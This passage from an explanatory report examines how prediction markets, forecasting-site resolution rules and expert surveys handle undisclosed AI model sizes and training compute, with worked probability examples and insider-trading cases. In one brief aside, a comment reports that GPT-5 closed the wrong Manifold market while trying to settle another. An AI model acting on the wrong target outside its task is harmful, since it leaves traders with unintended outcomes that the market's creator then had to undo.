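| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | 2.1% |

In June, a presidential commission blamed the seals in Thiokol's boosters. The fall in the share price had taken about $200 million off Thiokol's value. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that the disaster eventually cost the company about the same: $7 million in settlements, a $10 million forfeit to NASA, $40 million in forgone profit on repairs and $150 million in profit on a contract it didn't bid for. (The two largest items assume a 10% profit margin, so the close match is partly luck.)

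Thiokol's shares might have fallen furthest simply because the company depended most on the shuttle. Readers debated this explanation in the comments on Crooked Timber's post *Crowds and market caps* (2005). James Surowiecki, who had told the story in a book, replied that it might account for part of the gap, but that Thiokol also made airbags, salt and chemicals. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that greater dependence on NASA would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. In *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (1996), Blose, Bornkamp and colleagues also found that the market had singled out Thiokol, though they say it took days.

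The market's reaction was less clear in the first half hour. Martin Marietta was down 8.5% at 12:06 p.m., while Thiokol was down only 6% when its shares next traded at 12:36. The next day's *New York Times* headline also pointed to Martin Marietta's fuel tank. Thiokol's trading halt was the better clue, because buyers had kept trading open in the other three companies' shares.

Nobody knows how the information reached the market. Thiokol engineers had recommended postponing the launch that morning because of the cold, so some people had good reason to suspect the seals. Maloney and Mulherin found no recorded sales by Thiokol insiders that day, but engineers and junior managers did not have to report their trades. The prices may have become accurate without anyone making much money. Together, everyone who sold Thiokol shares before the halt avoided at most $113,575 in losses, and someone who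 bought the other three companies' shares as they fell and sold them at the end of the day would have made only $23,625.

Both cases had four main candidates, so a random guess would have been right one time in four. People also retell these cases because the market was right, and neither study examines secrets that share prices failed to reveal. The cases show that prices can reveal hidden facts, but not how often they do.

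### What size markets lack

About $60 million worth of Thiokol shares traded on the day of the disaster, so even a small informational advantage could be profitable. Share traders could also profit without anyone publishing the secret. Lithium Corporation's sales doubled in 1955 and nearly doubled again in 1956, so its shareholders would have benefited even if the bomb's fuel had stayed classified. Thiokol's losses did depend on investigators finding the fault, but an inquiry was practically certain, and a seller could take the money the same day.

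A bet on a model's size normally pays only after someone with access confirms the number. Until then, a trader can profit only by selling the bet to someone who will pay more. Shares are a poor substitute because no listed company's profits depend closely on the parameter count of one model. Makers of memory chips sell more when models grow, but they supply many developers.

### Four prices on Manifold

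Manifold's traders mostly use a play currency called mana (Ṁ), and new users receive Ṁ1,000 free. Its size markets include Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?*, Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have fewer parameters than GPT-4?* and Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 100 trillion parameters?*. The table also includes the GPT-4.5 question, and all four markets were open on the dates shown:

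| Claim | Probability | Traders | Volume | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 has more than 1 trillion parameters | 93% | 54 | Ṁ5,500 | 9 May 2026 |
| GPT-5 has fewer parameters than GPT-4 | 28% | 109 | Ṁ19,000 | 25 March 2026 |
| GPT-4.5 has more parameters than Grok 3 | 91% | – | – | 30 October 2025 |
| GPT-5 has more than 100 trillion parameters | 15% | 14 | Ṁ528 | 14 April 2025 |

The 1-trillion market has the most carefully written rules. They require confirmation from OpenAI or Microsoft, from their current or former executives, or from someone who worked on GPT-5. A journalist who clearly relays such a source also counts. If OpenAI announced several GPT-5 models together, any one of them above a trillion is enough for a "yes". The rules don't specify total or active parameters, and the creator said that the count would follow whatever an employee or journalist reported. (The market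 once closed by mistake. According to a comment, GPT-5 was trying to settle a different market and settled this one, and the creator reopened it.)

The market comparing the next model with GPT-4 is much vaguer. Its title names GPT-5, but its description refers to "the next big model" after GPT-4, which could mean GPT-4.5. A trader asked which model counts, then noticed that the market's creator had deleted their account.

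The comments suggest that these market prices reflect public evidence rather than inside information. One trader thought OpenAI had built GPT-5 on GPT-4o and that GPT-5 was therefore very likely to be smaller than GPT-4. Another guessed 2–3 trillion parameters from the ratio of output to input API prices and the discounts for repeated input. A third argued from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b that the company could train a similar model with 1.75 trillion parameters for about $100 million. None claimed to have seen the actual parameter count. A forecaster who has already considered API prices and the GPT-4 leaks should therefore not treat the market as independent confirmation.

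The 91% for GPT-4.5 is compatible with Epoch's estimate that Grok 3 used much more training compute, because xAI could have trained a smaller model on more data. OpenAI also charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, more than twice its price for GPT-4, which made it easy to believe that the model was very large.

### Do the prices agree with one another?

The first two prices can be compared if GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters and both questions refer to the same model. The 1-trillion market then gives a 7% chance that GPT-5 has a trillion parameters or fewer, and the GPT-4 market gives a 28% chance that it has fewer than 1.8 trillion. The difference is the chance that it lies between them:

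$$P(1 < N < 1.8) = 0.28 - 0.07 = 0.21$$

where *N* is GPT-5's parameter count in trillions. That leaves 72% for 1.8 trillion or more. These probabilities are coherent, meaning that no combination of bets at these prices would guarantee a profit.

The check is easy to pass, because any price of at least 7% on the GPT-4 question would have been coherent. The check also depends on the leaked size of GPT-4. If GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters, as Semafor reported, the two markets would be pricing practically the same claim at 7% and 28%. A trader could then bet against both statements for 79 cents and be sure of receiving $1, provided someone confirmed the size. If the GPT-4 market is really about GPT-4.5, the difference between the two prices is meaningless.

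If the logarithm of GPT-5's size follows a bell curve, the two prices imply a median of about 2.6 trillion parameters and a 90% interval from 0.9 to 7.8 trillion. The median is close to Li's estimate of 2.0 trillion for GPT-5. But a bell curve can always fit two prices exactly, so the fit doesn't show that the shape is right.

The same curve gives practically no chance of more than 100 trillion parameters, whereas Manifold's traders gave 15% in April 2025. That was four months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the prices don't strictly contradict each other. But 15% was hard to defend even then, given Erdil's estimate a few months earlier of the cost of serving such a model.

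### Small markets and distant payoffs

A price of 15% can persist because traders earn so little by correcting it. Someone certain that GPT-5 had fewer than 100 trillion parameters could bet 85 mana against the claim and receive 100. If the market settled at the end of 2030, the return would be 18% over more than five and a half years, or about 2.9% a year. If nobody publishes the size, the trader may get only the stake back. Metaculus, another forecasting site, closed RyanBeck's (2022) question about GPT-4's size as "Ambiguous" in January 2025.

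The same problem can keep the price of a likely claim too low. A trader who is sure that GPT-5 has more than a trillion parameters and buys at 93% earns at most 7.5% by the end of 2030, or about 1.6% a year. If the trader thinks confirmation has only a 10% chance, the expected return over the whole period is 0.75%. Prices near 0% or 100% therefore tend to be less extreme than confident traders' beliefs.

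Manifold lent traders mana against their open bets, which let them keep trading while they waited. The creator of the 1-trillion market therefore thought the delay hardly mattered, but the loans didn't make it any more likely that a bet would ever pay out.

Trading is also too thin for the price to follow new evidence closely. In July 2025, just before GPT-5's release, the 1-trillion claim stood at 87% on Manifold, with 51 traders and a volume of Ṁ4,078. By May 2026, GPT-5 had been public for nine months and Li had published size estimates, but the market had gained only three traders and about Ṁ1,400 in volume. Two new users could have traded that much with their free mana. In the larger GPT-4 market, a single Ṁ1,000 bet made up about a twentieth of the volume.

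Play-money prices can still be informative, because people trade for reputation or fun as well as money. Manifold claims that its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average. But that figure can only come from settled questions, so it is weak evidence about questions that may never settle, where traders have less reason to correct a mistake.

The 93% is therefore decent evidence that traders think GPT-5 has more than a trillion parameters. The difference between 93% and, say, 88% or 97% means very little.

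### Trading by insiders

People with inside information can gain much more from markets on release dates than from markets on model size. Traders can bet real money on release dates, and these markets settle soon after a public launch. Bets on the release of one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information.

In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the company's policy, which forbids employees from using such information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the bets.

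Polymarket, one of the largest real-money markets, records its trades on a public blockchain, so outsiders can follow an account without knowing who owns it. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious on events related to OpenAI, based on signs such as account age, trading history and bet size. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says these positions included bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and its video model Sora. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its browser.

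These patterns don't prove insider trading, because a new account that bets heavily and wins looks the same whether its owner was informed or lucky. Heavy bets that lose attract less suspicion. None of the reported examples concerned a parameter count.

Much of the visible enforcement in 2026 came from employers and the platforms. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, fined an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*). Kalshi also reported suspicious trades to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator. By June, the platforms were hurrying to curb insider trading as Congress became involved, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). In October, Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026)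 described another set of suspiciously successful bets.

The argument for letting insiders trade is that they have information nobody else has. Newhard thinks insiders may have helped drive the early rise in Lithium Corporation's shares in 1954, when US courts had not yet barred trading on inside information. If OpenAI's engineers could bet freely and for large sums, a market on GPT-5's size might well be more accurate than any quiz or price regression. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, makes a narrower argument for open markets, which is that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*).

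Other traders object that they pay for this accuracy. In the earlier example, a tenth of orders came from people who knew the answer. A dealer who bought and sold at 50 cents would lose 50 cents on each of those orders, an average of 5 cents per order overall. To break even, the dealer has to buy at 45 cents and sell at 55, which makes trading more expensive for everyone. If ordinary traders leave until half of all orders come from insiders, the dealer has to buy at 25 cents and sell at 75. The market may then have too little trading to attract anyone, including the insiders.

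Outsiders can be harmed too, because an accurate price reveals the secret to everyone. RAND suppressed Alchian's memo for this reason, although he had used only public information. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes the same danger in current markets. For an AI developer, the harm would be commercial, because rivals could read the price as easily as forecasters could.

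Insiders may also be able to influence the outcome. An employee who has bet on a late release could try to delay it. On Manifold's 1-trillion market, confirmation from someone who worked on GPT-5 is enough to settle the question, so an engineer holding a winning bet could collect by leaking the parameter count.

At present, that engineer would risk a job for a little play money. This limits what we can infer from nobody having pushed the price down from 93%. In a large cash market, anyone who knew that GPT-5 had fewer than a trillion parameters could buy the winning side for 7 cents on the dollar, so a price that stayed at 93% would be good evidence that nobody had such knowledge. On Manifold, people who have it have little reason to trade, even if the price is badly wrong.

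## How forecasting questions are settled when the answer is not published

A bet on a model's size pays only when someone accepts a number as the answer. The question's resolution rule determines who decides and what evidence they may use. When the developer publishes nothing, two people with the same beliefs about a model can reasonably give very different forecasts if their questions have different resolution rules.

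### What each rule makes people predict

Six rules cover most questions about hidden sizes. Many questions combine two, one for disclosure and one for silence.

| Rule | What settles the question | What forecasters have to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Official confirmation | A statement by the developer | The number the developer would give if it gave one |
| Credible reporting | Press reports | The number journalists will publish |
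| Named third party | An estimate by a group such as Epoch | The result of that group's method |
| Writer's judgement | Whatever the question's writer finds convincing | The writer's opinion |
| Last price | The market's own closing price | What other traders will pay |
| Annulment | Nothing, and traders get their money back | The answer in cases where another rule applies |

Press reports arrive sooner than official statements, but a question's answer may depend on which report comes first. One Manifold market is about how much compute went into training the first system to reach AI Safety Level 3, one of Anthropic's categories for dangerous capabilities. The first credible report settles it, and a one-week poll of users can decide what counts as credible. Under a similar rule, a question about GPT-4's parameter count could have been settled at 1 trillion in March 2023, when Semafor published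 that figure without giving a source, even though SemiAnalysis reported 1.8 trillion in July.

A reporting rule can also change what a question is about. Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* resolves "yes" only if credible media report such a run before 2025, so a lack of reports apparently counts as "no". A trader who knew of a secret run and bet on "yes" would have lost money.

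When a question is settled by a named third party's estimate, forecasters need to know that group's methods as well as the model. Manifold's *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* settles on OpenAI's own number or, failing that, on the first credible estimate in a linked database, presumably Epoch's. Shortly before GPT-5's release, traders gave 11% to the options below 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch later argued that GPT-5 had used less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch's benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, and if Epoch keeps that figure and puts GPT-5 below it, one of those options will win. But the hardware assumptions in Epoch's cost analysis imply about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5. In that case, GPT-5 could have used less compute than GPT-4.5 and still fall in the next option up, to which traders gave 28%.

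The question's writer has the most power over the outcome when the rule requires judgement. The market on whether GPT-4.5 or Grok 3 is larger, *Which LLM has more parameters?*, settles when the answer is "generally well known", so an error that enough people repeat could settle it. Manifold's *How many parameters does the OpenAI Sora model unveiled in February 2024* lets its creator decide which media reports are reliable. Even people acting in good faith may be unable to apply a vague condition. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. The two bettors needed an arbiter to decide what the condition meant.

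Settling at the last price avoids the need for an answer. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* describes an option called MKT, with which the creator picks a percentage. If it is 30%, someone with 100 "yes" shares receives 30 mana and someone with 100 "no" shares receives 70. When the creator picks the closing price, traders are mostly betting on one another. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer publishes the count, in which case the claim would prove true 75% of the time, and otherwise the market pays its closing price. A trader who expects that price to be 90% should pay up to

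$$0.05 \times 0.75 + 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.89$$

So a high price can persist because traders expect it to. A trader with enough money can also push the price up just before the close and collect more on shares bought earlier. The manipulator's risk is that the developer publishes the count after all, but the chance of that is only 5%.

Annulment closes a question without an answer. Metaculus, where people submit probabilities and receive scores instead of trading, labels a question "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, including when "available material is silent on the information being sought". It uses "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question was flawed or one of its assumptions failed. It does not score forecasts in either case. Manifold labels annulled questions "N/A" and reverses every trade.

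Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* points out that reversing every trade also takes back the profits of people who predicted a price movement correctly and then sold. Many traders don't expect this. A trader who buys at 60% and sells at 90% may lose the gain years later if the developer never publishes the answer and the market resolves N/A.

### Five Metaculus questions about GPT-4

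Metaculus has hosted two questions on GPT-4's training compute and two on its parameter count. The compute questions are Tamay (2022), *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*, and Barnett (2022), *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used*. The parameter questions are Metaculus (2020), *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)*, and Beck (2022), *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*. In the table, "middle half" means the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the community's combined forecast.

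| Question | Open for forecasts | Median | Middle half | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (Tamay) | January 2022 – October 2023 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.9 × 10²⁴ – 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute (Barnett) | November 2022 – January 2025 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.0 – 9.1 × 10²⁴ | "Ambiguous" |
| Parameters (2020) | July 2020 – July 2021 | 3.6 trillion | 1.4 – 8.9 trillion | "Ambiguous" |
| Parameters (Beck) | December 2022 – January 2025 | 1.765 trillion | 1.68 – 1.85 trillion | "Ambiguous" |

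OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so Metaculus must have accepted an outside estimate when it settled Tamay's question on 23 October 2023. The most likely source is Epoch, which estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Metaculus was already using that number. *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023), which opened on the site on 30 May, describes 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP as about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The Manifold market on GPT-5's compute, apparently also by Tamay, falls back on an outside database too.

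Barnett's question asked for the same quantity in different units. Epoch's estimate was still available when Metaculus closed the question on 1 January 2025, so a lack of estimates can't explain why it ended without an answer. Its rule may have required better evidence than an outside estimate, or the administrators may have read a similar rule more strictly.

The difference affected people's scores, because the community's record on GPT-4's compute includes the forecast on Tamay's question but leaves out the worse one on Barnett's. If 2.1 × 10²⁵ is right, the median was off by a factor of 1.6 on Tamay's question and 5.4 on Barnett's. The accepted figure is also more than twice the upper quartile on Barnett's question, according to a slightly earlier copy of the Metaculus forecasts.

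Oddly, the median on Barnett's question stayed low for 14 months after Metaculus had accepted a much higher number elsewhere. Only 24 people ever forecast on it, and many had probably stopped checking the question. Anyone who expected it to end without a score had little reason to come back.

Tamay's forecasters were scored on how well they predicted Epoch's estimate. Epoch gives its GPT-4 estimate its lowest confidence label. If the leaked hardware details are wrong, some forecasters may have lost points for being closer to the truth than Epoch was.

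Forecasts on the parameter count changed far more between the two questions. The middle half of forecasts spanned about a factor of six in the 2020 question, but lies within about 5% of the median in Beck's. No method based on price, speed or remembered facts is nearly that precise, so the forecasters can't have reached such close agreement by measuring the model.

The obvious explanation is the rumour that GPT-4 has 1.76 trillion parameters, a figure that comes from multiplying two numbers in George Hotz's 2023 podcast interview. The median of 1.765 trillion is 0.3% higher. The middle half also includes SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.8 trillion, but not Semafor's 1 trillion.

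A narrow range around 1.76 trillion was a sensible forecast. If Metaculus accepted any number, it would most likely be the one everybody repeated, and if it accepted none, nobody would lose points. But the range shows how sure forecasters were about the number Metaculus would accept, so a reader who takes it as a range for GPT-4's real size will be far too confident. The range also doesn't confirm Hotz's claim, because forecasters would have given the same range if he had been wrong.

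Secrecy is a good explanation for how Beck's question ended, because by January 2025 GPT-4 had been public for almost two years and OpenAI had still not given its size. It doesn't explain how the 2020 question ended, because Metaculus closed that one on 1 January 2023, more than two months before OpenAI released GPT-4 and declined to describe it.

A fifth question supports a more mundane explanation. Barnett (2021), in *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?*, asked for a date that was bound to become public, yet Metaculus marked the question "Ambiguous" on the same day as the 2020 parameter question. Perhaps this was because both questions were written on the assumption that GPT-4 would be out by the end of 2022. The label doesn't show the reason, because Metaculus also used "Ambiguous" for flawed questions until it introduced "Annulled" in April 2023.

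Annulment can remove very confident forecasts from the record too. A Metaculus (2024) question asked whether the US government would find that someone had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The community put the probability at 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025. On the same day, President Trump revoked the executive order that had required developers to report such training runs, which may explain the annulment.

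Questions without a score are common enough to matter when people quote a platform's accuracy. Prieto (2023) analysed 111 AI questions that the foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had a clear answer. (Some of the others were not yet due, since the longest ran for more than six years.)

### What the price means when silence annuls the bets

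Suppose a market asks whether a closed model has more than a trillion parameters, and returns all bets if the developer hasn't disclosed the count by the deadline. Let *H* be the claim that the count is above a trillion and *D* the event that the developer discloses it in time. Someone who buys "yes" at a price *p* gains 1 − *p* if *D* happens and *H* is true, loses *p* if *D* happens and *H* is false, and gets the money back if *D* doesn't happen:

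$$\text{expected profit} = P(H \text{ and } D)\,(1-p) - P(\text{not } H \text{ and } D)\,p$$

Traders buy while this is positive and sell while it is negative, so the price settles where it is zero:

$$p = \frac{P(H \text{ and } D)}{P(D)} = P(H \mid D)$$

If we ignore fees and the cost of waiting, the price therefore equals the probability that the model has more than a trillion parameters, given that its developer discloses the count. This can be very different from the plain probability *P*(*H*), because traders neither gain nor lose money if the developer stays silent.

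Let *h* be the traders' belief that the model is above a trillion. Let *a* be the chance of disclosure if it is and *b* the chance if it isn't. Then

$$p = \frac{ha}{ha + (1-h)b}$$

With even prior odds, a 30% chance of disclosure above a trillion and a 10% chance below, the price is

$$p = \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.15}{0.20} = 75\%$$

The traders think the claim is as likely to be false as true, and none of them is making a mistake. The same traders would set other prices if the market treated silence differently:

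| If the developer stays silent | Price |
|---|---|
| Traders get their money back | 75% |
| "No" wins | 15% |
| Each side receives half | 55% |
| A third party decides and is right 80% of the time | 52% |

If silence counts as "no", buyers win only when the model is large and the developer discloses it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If a third party settles the question instead, the price in this example is close to what traders believe, because every case gets settled, even though the third party is wrong in a fifth of them.

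The distortion depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{h}{1-h} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

so the price equals the belief when disclosure is equally likely either way, however unlikely that is. The discussion on Manifold's page about N/A reached a similar rule without the algebra, which is that the chance of annulment should be the same in every world the market is trying to tell apart. Its example of a market that breaks the rule is one on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas. The creator bets on "yes", pays out if they come, and finds an excuse to annul the market if they don't.

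When disclosure is rare, a small difference in a developer's willingness to disclose can substantially change the price in a market that returns bets after silence. The company in the discussion of silence stays silent with probability 98% if its model has fewer than a trillion parameters and 95% if it has more, so a forecaster learns almost nothing from its silence. But the chances of disclosure are 2% and 5%, and bets count only if the company discloses, so a trader with even prior odds should pay 71% for "yes, more than a trillion".

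In the extreme case, *b* is zero. Metaculus warns against questions that can realistically end only in "yes" or in annulment. An example would be a question that settles as "yes" if a developer confirms more than a trillion parameters but can never settle as "no". By the formula, anyone who thinks the claim is possible at all should price the question at 100%.

One trader on Manifold suggested opening a second market on whether the first will end as N/A. That would reveal the chance of disclosure, 20% in the main example, but the belief *P*(*H*) could still be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Cases where the developer discloses the answer contribute 0.2 × 0.75, or 15 percentage points, and cases where it doesn't could contribute anything from 0 to 80 points. Narrowing the range for *P*(*H*) requires a judgement about why developers stay silent.

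### GPT-5 on Manifold and GPT-4 on Polymarket

Manifold's market on whether GPT-5 has more than a trillion parameters uses a version of the official-source rule that also accepts company insiders and journalists who clearly rely on them. The rules exclude rumours, so another leak like the GPT-4 one would not be enough without an identifiable insider behind it. An estimate like Li's would not be enough either.

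The rules annul the market if OpenAI ceases to exist, confirms that there will be no GPT-5, or fails to release it by 2030. They don't cover OpenAI releasing GPT-5 but keeping its size secret, which is what happened. The market's creator has said in the comments that it will stay open until 2030 if there is no information, and seemed to expect it to resolve N/A after that.

Judging by the price, traders seem to expect the same. If the question resolved "no" without official confirmation, a price of 93% would make sense only if they thought confirmation at least 93% likely, which is hard to believe of a company that has withheld such numbers since 2023. So the 93% is probably an estimate of the chance that GPT-5 has more than a trillion parameters, given that an official source confirms its size.

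It is unclear whether the price should be corrected up or down, because a company might like to announce a large number, as Alibaba did, or might prefer to show how much it can do with a small model. If confirmation is three times as likely for a model above a trillion parameters as for one below, a price of 93% corresponds to a belief of 82%. If it is a third as likely, the belief is 98%.

Traders may not even get the refund they expect from an N/A resolution. Astral Codex Ten has quoted a plan by Manifold to stop creators from choosing N/A in typical cases, because traders had been cashing out profits that Manifold later had to take back. One user objected that questions like "if I read this book, will I like it?" can't work without N/A, and that he had already promised his traders that option.

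Polymarket took a different approach with GPT-4, asking whether the model had at least 500 billion parameters. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) noted that GPT-4 had come out about a month after the market opened and that OpenAI hadn't said how many parameters it had. The market's resolution source was a "consensus of credible reporting", so it could be settled without OpenAI publishing the count. The threshold also made it easier to settle than a question about the exact count, because the estimates from Semafor and SemiAnalysis differed by a factor of 1.8 but were both well above 500 billion.

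Someone must also decide whether a consensus exists. Polymarket's *Resolution* explains that anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and that the outcome stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. After a second dispute, holders of a separate crypto token called UMA debate the evidence and vote, so a trader in that market is predicting their vote. If the voters find that neither outcome applies, each share pays 50 cents.

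The market's final settlement is uncertain. Orrery's *Will GPT-4 have 500b+ parameters?*, a page built from Polymarket's public data, lists it at 50 cents with no trading volume. An equal split would leave that price, but so could a lack of trading. The price is therefore not evidence that traders thought the claim was as likely to be true as false, or that voters chose the equal split.

### Wording that changes the answer

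When a question compares the sizes of mixture-of-experts models, the answer can depend on the choice between total and active parameters. Manifold's market on whether GPT-5 has fewer parameters than GPT-4 doesn't specify which count applies. One trader guessed that GPT-5 has 2–3 trillion total parameters and about 32 billion active ones, and that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion total and 222 billion active. If these guesses are right, GPT-5 has more total parameters than GPT-4 but about one-seventh as many active ones.

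A question about total parameters should also state which numbers count as parameters. The creator of the trillion-parameter market expected the reported count to include the embeddings and to exclude the extra numbers that training software keeps for each parameter and then discards. Such details rarely matter for a threshold of a trillion, but they could decide a question with narrow ranges or a threshold close to most estimates.

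"GPT-5" and "GPT-4" are also too vague as names. One trader on the comparison market asked whether the question referred to the initial release of both, and another suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4o smaller without renaming it. The trillion-parameter market defines "GPT-5" much more clearly. It covers the models that OpenAI announced together under that name and excludes later variants, smaller distilled versions, and models called GPT-5 only inside the company. Even so, a question about one specific model, such as the one behind a particular API snapshot, is less open to dispute than one that accepts any member of a family.

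A later deadline usually makes the price easier to interpret. Developers may publish an old model's size, or release its weights, once rivals can no longer learn much from it. If the chances of disclosure in the main example rose from 30% and 10% to 90% and 80%, the price would fall from 75% to 53%, close to the traders' belief of 50%. The drawback is a longer wait, during which the price may become outdated. The deadline also has to stay fixed. The creator of the Sora market first promised to resolve it N/A if the size was still unknown at the end of 2025, then said in July that this might happen sooner, which would leave less time for a disclosure.

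Changing the possible answers after trading has begun can be just as damaging. In the GPT-5 compute market, a trader noticed that a result of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fit two of the options. The creator redrew the ranges, and the trader sold everything because the options were no longer the ones he had bought. A trader can also predict the event correctly but lose on a detail of the rule. This is common enough that traders have a derogatory term for people it happens to, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

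When a developer may never publish a number, the most useful addition to a forecasting question is a dated fallback source. "Epoch's estimate" isn't specific enough if Epoch may revise it. Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 to 4.7 trillion parameters between two versions of the same paper, so a question using it could have resolved to either number, depending on whether it specified the first estimate or the latest. The question writer should also decide what happens if the source disappears. Unless a question rules it out, Metaculus tries to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one. For its most important questions, it can name a person or panel, called a resolution council, whose decision is final.

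For example, forecasters could predict the total number of parameters, including embeddings, in the largest model that OpenAI released as GPT-5 in August 2025. An official figure published by December 31, 2028 would settle the question. Without one, the estimate in Epoch's database on that date would settle it, and the question would be annulled only if the database had no estimate. Forecasters would still be predicting Epoch's estimate in most cases, but they would know that when they answered.

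## Expert surveys and rewards for answers that cannot be checked

When neither the developer nor a database gives a number, a question writer can still ask experts for their judgement. Organisers have asked panels about the cost and compute of training runs. No published expert survey seems to have asked for the parameter count of a closed model. (Metaculus hosted such questions about GPT-4, but anyone could answer them.)

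### The 2022 tournament's question on spending

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 89 experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They worked in teams and exchanged written arguments. On one question, they forecast the computing cost of the most expensive AI experiment, separately for the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Unreleased models counted, and a panel of experts would decide the answer if no authoritative source existed.

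Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the superforecasters' median for 2024 as $35 million, based on 31 or 32 people. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the experts' median as $60 million. "Expert" was a loose label, because about a third of them specialised in subjects other than AI or existential risk in general, and too few AI specialists answered to analyse separately.

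The superforecasters' median was already too low in 2023, when Epoch put the largest run at about $60 million. Metaculus later resolved its question *Most expensive AI training run by year* at $178 million for one year. If that year was 2024, the superforecasters were low by a factor of 5 and the experts by a factor of 3. The true answer may be higher, since Epoch thinks GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost nearly $500 million. The superforecasters were also overconfident. Half or more of them were at least 95% sure that spending would not exceed $70 million.

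The superforecasters' longer forecasts look worse. Hadshar calculates that their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply spending would double every 8.4 years. At that rate, $35 million in 2024 would grow to about $300 million in 2050, but Epoch estimates that xAI had already spent $490 million on Grok 4 by 2025. Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy predicted in 2020 that the most expensive run would reach $1 billion by 2025, about twice the Grok 4 estimate.

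The teams' written arguments show why so many people made the same mistake. One team thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, and another thought they had levelled off. Some argued that a shortage of text would keep models small. One team predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion is right, GPT-4 has about 26 times as many parameters as Chinchilla.

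Discussion didn't help on this question. The experts' forecasts started well above the superforecasters' and fell after the two groups talked. By contrast, neither side materially changed the other's views on the tournament's main questions about threats to humanity, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises the results. It gives no outcome for the spending question, but its AI results show the same kind of error. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from AI experts. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals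 did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Extending the trend would not have easily answered the spending question. One team pointed out that the earlier trend predicted a cost of $0.2 to $1.5 billion for the largest training run of 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million.

### Later questions about compute

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts. Its questions mostly concern things that become public, such as benchmark scores and electricity use, so it has produced little on quantities that developers withhold.

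The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question comes closer. Forecasters predict whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027, with separate forecasts for US and non-US developers. To settle the question, the initiative will use a developer's own statement if there is one and Epoch's estimate otherwise, whatever confidence label Epoch gives it. It will consult experts only if Epoch stops publishing estimates. In December 2025, the consensus was 81% for a US developer and 55% for a non-US one, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

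The 55% looks too high, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released the following April, used about 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training, a hundredth of the threshold. Forecasters also had to allow for the chance that a run might cross the threshold without the developer or Epoch publishing a figure.

### One analyst's judgement

A single expert can do the same work as a panel and has the advantage of applying one approach to many models. Thompson (2026) says he bases the estimates in his table of more than 800 models on a model's price, its benchmark gains over the previous generation, the chips available to train and serve it, and open-weight models of similar ability. He then adds news, rumours and private information from contacts at several developers, and has no formula for combining all this.

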